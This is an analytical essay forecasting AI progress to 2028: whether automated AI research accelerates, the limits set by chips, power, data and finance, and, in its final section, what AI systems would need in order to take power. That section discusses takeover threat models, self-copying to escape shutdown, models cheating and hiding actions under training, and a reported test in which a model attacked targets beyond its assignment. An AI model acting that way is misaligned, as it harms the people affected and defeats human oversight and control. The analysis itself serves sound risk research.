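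The loop can fade even in the middle column, where σ is 1. Doubling the AI workforce then multiplies R by only 2^(1−γ), so the loop accelerates only if (1 − γ) × λ is larger than β. In the accelerating example above, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5. If γ is 0.5, (1 − γ) × λ is only 0.3, and that loop fades. Davidson and Houlden assume σ = 1 and adjusted their estimates of r for it.

So a lot depends on σ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that responds by buying far more compute per employee can presumably use one in place of the other.

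Their first version gave a σ of 2.58, which would allow the loop to accelerate. Their second version counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company can afford, because small experiments may not reveal what works at full scale. It gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

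The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of a single calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. A single calculation became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages.

Both results are weak evidence. Good data on research compute wasn't available, so the paper assumes it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error in the ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second version is affected most. That is because a fixed ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments a company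 could run stayed the same for ten years.

Researchers' own guesses suggest a weaker bottleneck. The *AI 2027* team asked some of them what would happen with a tenth of their compute, and according to Forethought they expected to progress 40% more slowly. With σ at 0.5 in the example above, the same cut would reduce the research input by 82%. But the researchers were imagining a shortage of chips. Having hundreds of times more labour than today is much further from anyone's experience.

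History gives some support to the idea that compute is a bottleneck. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel argued that many capable people were trying to make models reason in 2022, yet it worked only once companies had far more compute. Greenblatt replied that plenty of compute lets researchers get away with bugs and poorly chosen settings. He thought people could probably have got interesting results in mathematics from a model as old as GPT-3 if they had got the details right. On his account, a large supply of careful AI labour could have made up for some of the missing compute.

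Compute may also limit the value of discoveries after researchers make them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of innovations that help more in larger training runs. An automated laboratory that found more of these might not benefit until it had bigger computers. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that AI working with a fixed number of chips might look for other methods.

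### Is the loop already strong enough?

Economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR try to avoid guessing the shape of the production function. They multiply three quantities: the return to research (the ratio r), how much better AI raises research effort, and how much better software raises AI ability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of people and chips stays fixed. If it is below 1, progress gradually stops unless something else keeps growing.

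They set r at 1 and use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the third quantity at 6.5. The product passes 1 if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by more than about 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1.

To test whether AI-driven AI research can sustain its own acceleration, the authors start with the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. They spread that gain over the 16 points by which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

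A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.59. Each 1% of efficiency gained through extra staff or chips then leads AI to add another 0.59%, which leads to a further 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. If companies keep adding staff and chips, efficiency could eventually improve at about 2.4 times the rate it would have without AI's help, but the loop would still die down if they stopped. METR's finding of a roughly doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain itself.

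The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the figure has been rising. By October, Anthropic staff were estimating their gain at about twelvefold in informal polls. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would mean more than 15% per point if the models had gained fewer than about seven points in between. The polls are weak evidence, but a calculation whose result could reverse within a few months gives little reason to doubt a forecast for 2027.

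A self-sustaining loop may not stay self-sustaining either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. Suppose training consists of two steps that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of only 1.8. If that step needed no compute at all, the total would halve, and further progress would depend entirely on the other step. Some parts also have natural limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

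Some direct evidence suggests that AI runs out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. In a later METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The result for the agents comes from a single run, and a better model might find improvements that these agents missed.

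### Research taste, and work that is hard to check

AI agents seem to run out of good ideas partly because they lack research taste. Better taste would also ease the compute bottleneck. In the σ = 0.5 example, unlimited labour could at most double the research input, and that limit would remain if the AI had poor taste. If the AI chose experiments well enough to learn three times as much from each, the limit would rise to six times the original input.

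Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how wide the gap between these skills had become by early 2026 ("SWE" is software engineering). In its tests, AI agents attempted two software projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years. They completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work, with low-quality code. On a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing their time. The results of this task were also easy to check, so difficulty in checking does not explain the agents' weaker performance.

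AI succeeded with software because software is easy to check. An agent can write its own tests and keep fixing the program until it passes, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. The author estimated that on easily checked tasks that need no new ideas, AI could handle jobs around 20 times as long as on METR's standard test suite.

Not much AI research is like this, though some tasks are, such as writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description or building simple internal tools. But finding out whether a change improves a full-scale training run requires an expensive run, and someone has to interpret ambiguous results. The author thought that if AI's skill at using expensive resources kept improving at the same rate, it would take at least several years to match that of top human experts.

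The same author still came away expecting faster progress, which weakens this as a reason to expect the loop to stall. The author raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One reason was that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, where very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a lot, though they would still need people to supply the ideas.

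Greenblatt and Patel debated whether training could close the gap. Greenblatt argued that AI research is unusually easy to practise. A company can set its model thousands of small exercises, such as training a tiny model on eight chips, and reward it for better results. The model can measure its partial progress, which a mathematician working on a proof can't do. Improvements also tend to add up, so the model doesn't need a single brilliant discovery.

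Patel doubted that this would produce new ways of thinking. His example was the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, data and compute. Rewarding a model for finding something like that would take much longer and cost much more than rewarding it for speeding up a small training run. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that scaling laws take very little time to explain. He thought AI's weakness was its lack of intuition about the messy details of experiments.

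Patel then suggested that the shallow discoveries would be used up by 2030, leaving research as hard as the frontier of mathematics. Greenblatt conceded that this could be right, but still expected most of the work to be complicated infrastructure and good intuition about experiments. They disagree about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and nobody can measure its future value. In the end, Patel said Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that several years of progress could happen in one.

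However, Greenblatt did not support the 2027 forecasts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, followed by perhaps four or five years of progress in a single year. He thought AI already matched mediocre researchers, but said that being mediocre at machine learning research is "not that helpful". METR's study, which appeared after that conversation, found a larger speed-up than he had expected for 2026, which is a reason to move his dates somewhat earlier.

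AI's research taste is improving, though it is hard to say how fast. In an Anthropic test reported by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But making one good decision in a project is easier than running the whole project.

Weak research taste is probably the most likely of these obstacles to matter before 2029, because it could delay full automation. Compute shortages and falling returns might take effect only after AI had become much more capable.

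AI that automates its own research might also remain narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will accelerate first in areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and progress slowly in messier ones. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. The usual reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also consider possible, is that an excellent automated researcher could discover how to make AI learn the messier skills from much less data.

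### What a fading loop would look like in data

The clearest sign that AI-driven research was slowing down would be that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability took longer and longer to halve, even as AI did more of the research. Benchmark scores alone would not show this, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people, which could keep scores rising while AI's own contribution levelled off.

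Another sign would be a large increase in AI labour with little effect on the pace of progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies keep increasing AI labour on that scale and software efficiency improves no faster, the σ = 0.5 column of the table above is probably the right one. If each new model in experiments like the one with NanoGPT levelled off at about the same point as the last, that would be small-scale evidence of the same thing.

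The productivity gain from each new ECI point would also stay below about 15%, or start to fall. If taste were the obstacle, AI would keep getting better at tasks like speeding up code, while people still chose experiments and interpreted surprising results.

A year of data might not be enough to tell whether the loop is accelerating or fading. In the two invented cases at the start, the first four doublings take about 11 months in the accelerating loop and about 13 months in the fading one. This difference of roughly 20% is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic. A growth spurt could also make a fading loop look like an accelerating one for several months.

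Better measurements of efficiency would help most in answering this question. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. Anthropic removed estimates of this kind, among other material, from METR's report.

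## Could shortages of chips, power, data or money slow progress in time?

AI companies depend on outside supplies of chips, electricity, data and money, and any of these could run short even if automated research goes well. Several forecasters expect a shortage around 2028, which may be too late to stop AI progress from accelerating in 2027.

### Chips and memory

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

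The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI was roughly quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled. If both trends continued, two companies starting with a 20% share and growing at OpenAI's rate would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. In this illustration, their growth would have to slow towards that of the world's total some time between mid-2028 and 2030, or sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded just as fast.

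After that, the companies could grow only as fast as chip production. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay by LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, estimated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips. AI could therefore expand quickly by taking over the remaining capacity. Once that was used up, growth would depend on new factories, and the reader expected production to grow only about 1.3x a year if investment also slowed.

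Memory may run short first. Large models need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, reports that he expects a severe memory shortage, with memory and processors both limiting AI by 2030. Neither supply seemed close to its limit in autumn 2026. The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled in one quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

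### Electricity and grid connections

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is above 10 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies have already started building much of the capacity they will use in 2028. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as much as the largest site today.

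Few sites already have a large grid connection and the necessary permits. Anthropic's partners dealt with this by developing five sites at once with different companies. Bigger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. But the delay applies mainly to a company's total compute. Its largest training runs could keep growing at the old rate for a while.

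Forecasters have previously expected electricity shortages to slow AI progress. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* argued that the next tenfold increase in chips would need a data centre of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which did not exist and would take years to build. The largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt, and companies have trained single models across several sites. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) considered limits from power, chips, data and delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030.

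### Data and training environments

Language models get most of their knowledge from predicting text, and the supply of text is finite. In 2025 Nesov calculated that a model making full use of 2026 hardware might ideally train on 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering, and developers had disclosed training sets of around 40 trillion. Training on the same text five times works nearly as well as using new text, so developers could stretch those 40 trillion tokens to about 200 trillion. By 2028 or 2029 the ideal amount would be 1,400 trillion, and Nesov doubted that repetition could make up the difference.

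Companies now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. This requires training environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks. Companies can make more environments, unlike old web pages, so there is no obvious date when they will run out. The limit is more likely to be how much models learn from them.

Nesov worried that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities the model already had. In one study he cites, the trained models did better when they had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. He expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. According to BetaKit, Christiano said the surge of AI-produced mathematics in October 2026 surpassed the previous decade. That surge is evidence against a low ceiling on what the training can achieve, but mathematics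 is unusually easy to check, and the same training may do much less for negotiation or management.

### Money

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US economic output. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their operations generate by the third quarter of 2026. Further growth therefore depends more and more on borrowing.

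Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders without that protection, who would also be repaid last, charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for the protected lenders. Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

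The Information argues that capital is the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and McKinsey's projection that demand will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Meeting that demand could require nearly $7 trillion. This is compatible with Epoch's conclusion, because investors who will fund next year's data centres may well refuse to fund those of 2030.

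### Why so many people say 2028

Compute grows because companies spend more and each dollar buys more computing. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that the cost of a frontier training system was rising about 2.35x a year and that compute per dollar was improving about 1.4x, so compute was growing roughly 3.3x a year. If costs kept rising that fast, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doubted anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success.

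If spending stops growing, training compute would grow by only 1.4x a year. Nesov calculated that training compute might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Epoch makes a similar argument about the whole industry. Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, sustaining 4x growth would require AI investment to more than double every year. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $4 trillion in 2029, or about 12% of today's US output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

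Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also expects a worldwide compute bottleneck in about 2028. In *My AI Opinions*, he lists this bottleneck as one reason AI might arrive later than he thinks, because algorithmic progress could depend on compute more than he expects. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he argues that training on checkable problems helps mainly by letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given ability falls fast and that Ord's data were thin. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord predicted appreciable slowing in 2027 or later, because he thought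 developers could first increase this kind of training perhaps a hundredfold. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore consistent with his prediction.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. If that growth continues, spending could grow for longer than Nesov assumed. But in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he argued in autumn 2026 that the fastest year of growth in model size was probably already over. By his rough estimate, the largest models grew tenfold in the year to September 2026. He expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four, because companies need new hardware to run such large models for customers.

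### What slower compute growth would do

Forecasters combine physical compute with software efficiency, also called algorithmic efficiency, as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. If the growth of physical compute falls to 2x, effective compute grows 6x a year. AI ability seems to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so the time a tenfold increase takes is a better guide to the pace of progress than the annual multiple. By that measure, the slowdown is milder than the fall from 15x to 6x suggests.

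| Invented case | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth continues | 5x | 3x | 15x | 10 months |
| Compute slows | 2x | 3x | 6x | 15 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms improve faster | 2x | 6x | 12x | 11 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms improve twice as fast | 2x | 9x | 18x | 10 months |
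| Compute and algorithms both slow | 2x | 2x | 4x | 20 months |

In the second row, progress that would have taken two years takes three. Efficiency would have to grow 7.5x a year to cancel the slowdown completely, which is a little less than twice the original pace of algorithmic progress. (Twice the pace means 9x a year, because efficiency then triples every six months.)

The fall from 5x to 2x removes about a third of the original pace, no matter how fast algorithms are improving. If a company had already doubled its overall pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, it would still progress at about 1.7 times the original pace. Some growth would continue even if spending froze. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* combines 3x from algorithms with 1.4x from better hardware, and gets a tenfold increase every 1.6 years.

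In the last row of the table, a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well. Nesov also thinks multiplying yearly efficiency gains together exaggerates long-run progress, because many improvements stop being relevant after a few years. He compares this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, but doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Another forum member replied that many of the important improvements have kept working at larger scales.

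### The plateau that was due in 2026

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible scenarios, including a "Plateau" in which several inputs run short together. It doesn't claim that this scenario is the most likely. Developers use up the good data, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, businesses adopt AI slowly, and investors lose patience. By late 2026, progress has levelled off.

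Then the leading company gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any earlier public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and by 2029 people treat AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. A wave of automated attacks follows. Even in this scenario, the plateau might last only until mid-2027.

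AI companies spent more than ever in 2026, so the scenario's assumption that investment dries up has clearly failed so far. Capabilities did not level off either. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. Slow adoption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's revenue, although much of the demand came from programming.

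The scenario was more accurate about the weaknesses of agents. In November, Epoch tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on work done by its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating on a test, much as the scenario predicted, but they were far more capable than the agents it described. Progress could still plateau starting in 2028, when limits on spending and chip supply are more likely to matter.

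### Would the limits arrive in time?

Christiano sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years, and thinks it reasonably likely that progress will continue for another ten years before it slows. If he meant growth in compute, the ten-year estimate is too strong, because the supply of new chips is already growing more slowly than in 2023 and AI investment can't double every year for long.

His claim is more convincing if he meant the growth of AI's abilities. A reader of Nesov's essay pointed out that companies take time to learn how to use the hardware they have bought. If the growth of compute slowed greatly by 2029, the reader didn't expect progress to become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Nesov doesn't particularly expect decades of slow progress, though he can't rule them out.

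Growth in training compute may already have slowed. Nesov estimates that training the leading models of 2026 took about 10²⁷ calculations, or 50 times as many as GPT-4 four years earlier. That is about 2.7x growth a year, well below Epoch AI's long-run trend of 5x. Companies rarely publish these figures now, and the largest training run that Epoch could document used about half as many calculations. If Nesov is right, AI progress sped up while training compute was growing more slowly, which makes a further slowdown in 2028 less reassuring.

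Companies have already ordered many of the chips for 2027 and started on the buildings. Anthropic's lenders, for example, expect to have paid out about $24 billion for its Google-designed chips by that summer. Barring something like a war over Taiwan or a market crash, shortages that begin in 2028 cannot prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. They could only limit what it does next, and the size of that effect depends on whether research can accelerate on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Shortages matter more if the SAR arrives later, for instance around 2030, when Greenblatt expected full automation.

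A shortage of chips could slow progress in 2027, because automated researchers need chips too. Spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch, while the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6x in a year. If the agents used 1% of a company's compute, seven more doublings would require more than all of it, so this growth could continue for only about half a year unless the agents came to need much less compute.

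AI companies' research also competes with their customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. A company could put its own research first, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for its next chips. This competition for chips could plausibly delay an SAR from late 2027 into 2028. It is much less likely to delay one beyond 2028, because the company that expects to reach an SAR first has the strongest reason to turn customers away.

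## What would AI systems need in order to take power by themselves?

Shortages probably won't prevent an SAR in 2027, so the near-term danger depends heavily on how far such a system would be from the capability needed to take power. To take power, AI systems would have to beat people trying to stop them, while an SAR only has to outperform human researchers.

### When AI counts as takeover-capable

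Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a definition that takes those people into account: AI is takeover-capable when plausible interventions on known human institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. For example, a government might force an AI company to tighten its security. After that point, convincing the world of the danger is much less useful.

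Greenblatt offered this definition in an online discussion, after another participant asked why today's AI didn't already meet his earlier one. That question arises because AI can help bring about a takeover that it could never carry out itself. A country that had today's AI and no competitors could use it to build better AI, and eventually use that better AI to dominate the world. The other participant suggested counting only AI systems that had more than a 25% chance of taking power themselves. These systems could use human helpers but would have to end up holding the power.

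Under Greenblatt's definition, whether AI systems are takeover-capable depends on what people could still do to stop them. Suppose AI agents secretly gained control of some of OpenAI's servers. If outsiders could defeat them by making OpenAI improve its security, the agents would not be takeover-capable, even though they had escaped their owner's control.

The other participant then asked what intervention could stop China if no other country could build powerful AI. China could make its own chips and put its data centres underground, so perhaps nothing would work in the long run. Greenblatt replied that a delay would count as success. He was trying to describe the point when even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

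His definition also covers a group of people who could use AI to seize power almost immediately and then resist any interference. That would be a human coup, so only the part about AI acting for itself matters for the capability bar.

The capability bar for taking power depends on defences. Suppose a group of AI agents would need two months to spread so widely that no government could shut them down. The agents would be above the bar if governments needed three months to notice, agree and act, but below it if governments had prepared well enough to act in one month. The bar can also fall while AI stays the same, for example if a company puts its agents in charge of the systems meant to detect misbehaving agents.

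### Would human-level ability be enough?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering people and working together. In his view, they wouldn't need plans that no human could think of, as the superintelligence does in many accounts of AI takeover.

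His argument rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. When training ends, the same chips can run a huge number of copies:

copies running for a year = training compute / (calculations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky estimated, using figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that if human-level AI arrived around 2036, the compute used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thought the number could reach billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

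Round numbers give a similar result of about 320 million copies, if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second. But 10³⁰ is about 1,000 times Nesov's estimate for the leading models of 2026. The table also assumes 10¹⁴ calculations a second per copy and, for the data centre, one copy per Nvidia H100 chip, which uses about a tenth of the chip's theoretical capacity.

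| Compute available | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of 10³⁰ calculations | 320 million |
| Training compute of a leading 2026 model, by Nesov's estimate | 320,000 |
| Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028, by Epoch AI's forecast | 3.7 million |

The argument from numbers is therefore much weaker for a takeover before the end of 2028 than in Karnofsky's version. A few hundred thousand human-level workers, or even a few million, would make a formidable company, but they wouldn't outnumber humanity's defenders. Unlike human workers, they wouldn't sleep, and they might think much faster. Their number could also grow through better software. If research by AI cut the computing power needed to run each model by a factor of 100, the Hyperion site alone could run 370 million copies. A near-term takeover by numbers would probably require an improvement like that first, or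 else AI well above human level.

Karnofsky also openly assumes that AI systems capable of human-like research and planning coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. This is a large assumption, because systems from different companies might have conflicting aims, and some might be loyal to people. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies doesn't help if the AI systems are willing to cooperate against humans. That is true, but it leaves open how likely such cooperation is.

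### Planning, motives and incentives

Even a large number of capable AI systems wouldn't take over unless something led them to try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups the prerequisites into three categories, which are planning ability, motives and incentives.

An AI needs to be able to make plans, follow them consistently, and recognise that gaining power could be part of a plan. A chatbot that can write a convincing essay about a coup doesn't necessarily have these abilities, because carrying out a real plan could take months of work, with many setbacks.

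AI systems have improved quickly at long tasks. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelance workers about ten hours. According to Infobae, he said AI systems did less than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by then. METR's tests had reached their limit by May 2026. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable.

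A takeover would require more reliability than either result shows. If a plan had ten steps as hard as those freelance jobs, and each had a 40% chance of working, all ten would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. At 95% per step, they would succeed 60% of the time. An agent can often retry a failed step, which makes the first figure too low, but some failures would alert the people it was trying to avoid. Freelance jobs also come with clear instructions, and nobody tries to stop the worker from finishing.

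Second, AI systems would need a goal that power would help them achieve. An AI that cared about what happened in the world over the following years might gain a great deal from controlling a government, while one that cared only about finishing its current answer would gain little.

Christiano thinks ordinary training could produce such motives. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results. He warned in September that this could teach AI agents to undermine human control, seek power and resources, and hide what they were doing, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, he also argued that models already cheat and lie to get high scores, and that they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. But wanting a high score on today's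 test is a much narrower motive than wanting to run the world, and Christiano's argument requires the first to grow into the second in at least some systems.

The third prerequisite is that a takeover looks better to the AI than its alternatives. In a simple version, an AI would attempt one if

p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of cooperating

where p is its estimate of the chance of success. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and cooperation is worth 60. It would then try only if p were above 0.6. If people treated it well enough to make cooperation worth 90, p would have to be above 0.9. An AI might also refuse at any odds because it objected to deceiving or harming people, and training could aim for that.

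Good behaviour from a weak AI is limited evidence about how a stronger one would behave. The weak AI might cooperate because it has no realistic chance of taking power. As its abilities grow, its chance of success rises, and the same motives could lead to a different choice.

### Hacking, persuasion and physical force

In his second lecture, Christiano described four areas in which AI might have an advantage over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Nobody can say exactly how an AI would use them, but the researcher Carl Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that forecasters don't need to know. They can assume, for example, that an advanced AI would be at least as good at politics as effective human politicians, and ask how far that alone would take it. Scott Alexander argues similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* that someone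 who thinks the CIA could kill him would still think so after coming up with a defence against one particular method.

This is a good reply to people who demand a detailed plan. It is less useful for predicting when a takeover might happen, because a forecaster still has to estimate how good AI will be in each area by 2028. Tests can inform some of those estimates.

The evidence is strongest for hacking. According to BetaKit, Christiano said that current systems had already proved adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by compromising software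 that those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The result is relevant to the model's motives as well as its ability, because the model went beyond its instructions. But a simulation can't show how real organisations would react in the weeks after a break-in, when they might disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police. Breaking into a network is also easier than keeping control of it once the owner knows.

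To survive a shutdown, AI systems would also need to copy themselves to computers their developers didn't control. The institute has tested the skills involved, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. By late 2025, two leading models had success rates above 60% on these tests, but the institute still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its earlier work had found that models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Later models are probably better at the individual skills, but the tests mostly examine one skill at a time, so they don't show whether a model could combine them while people were looking for it.

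*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking evidence on persuasion. In its experiment, AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. But donating after a conversation is very different from helping an AI against your own government, especially once your friends, the police and other AI systems have started to argue with you. An AI might need only a few such helpers, though, if they held important positions.

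Christiano expects AI to exploit existing disagreements as well. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that an AI could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". For example, an AI might help one political party in return for protection from the other. This would require less persuasive skill, because the party would already have reasons to accept.

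There is much less public evidence about robots and weapons. BetaKit reports that Christiano thinks increasingly powerful AI could create novel weapons and commandeer robots and other infrastructure. None of the tests above measures whether AI can do either. The hacking results suggest that AI might gain access to some machines, but those machines would still need electricity, spare parts and repairs. The number of machines an AI could control by 2028 also depends on how many machines people have built by then.

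Alexander points out that an AI that killed everyone without a plan would soon lose electricity, because the power plants would stop. Until robots could run the plants, the AI would have to keep people alive and persuade or coerce them to work. This dependence is one reason the bar may be higher than Christiano thinks.

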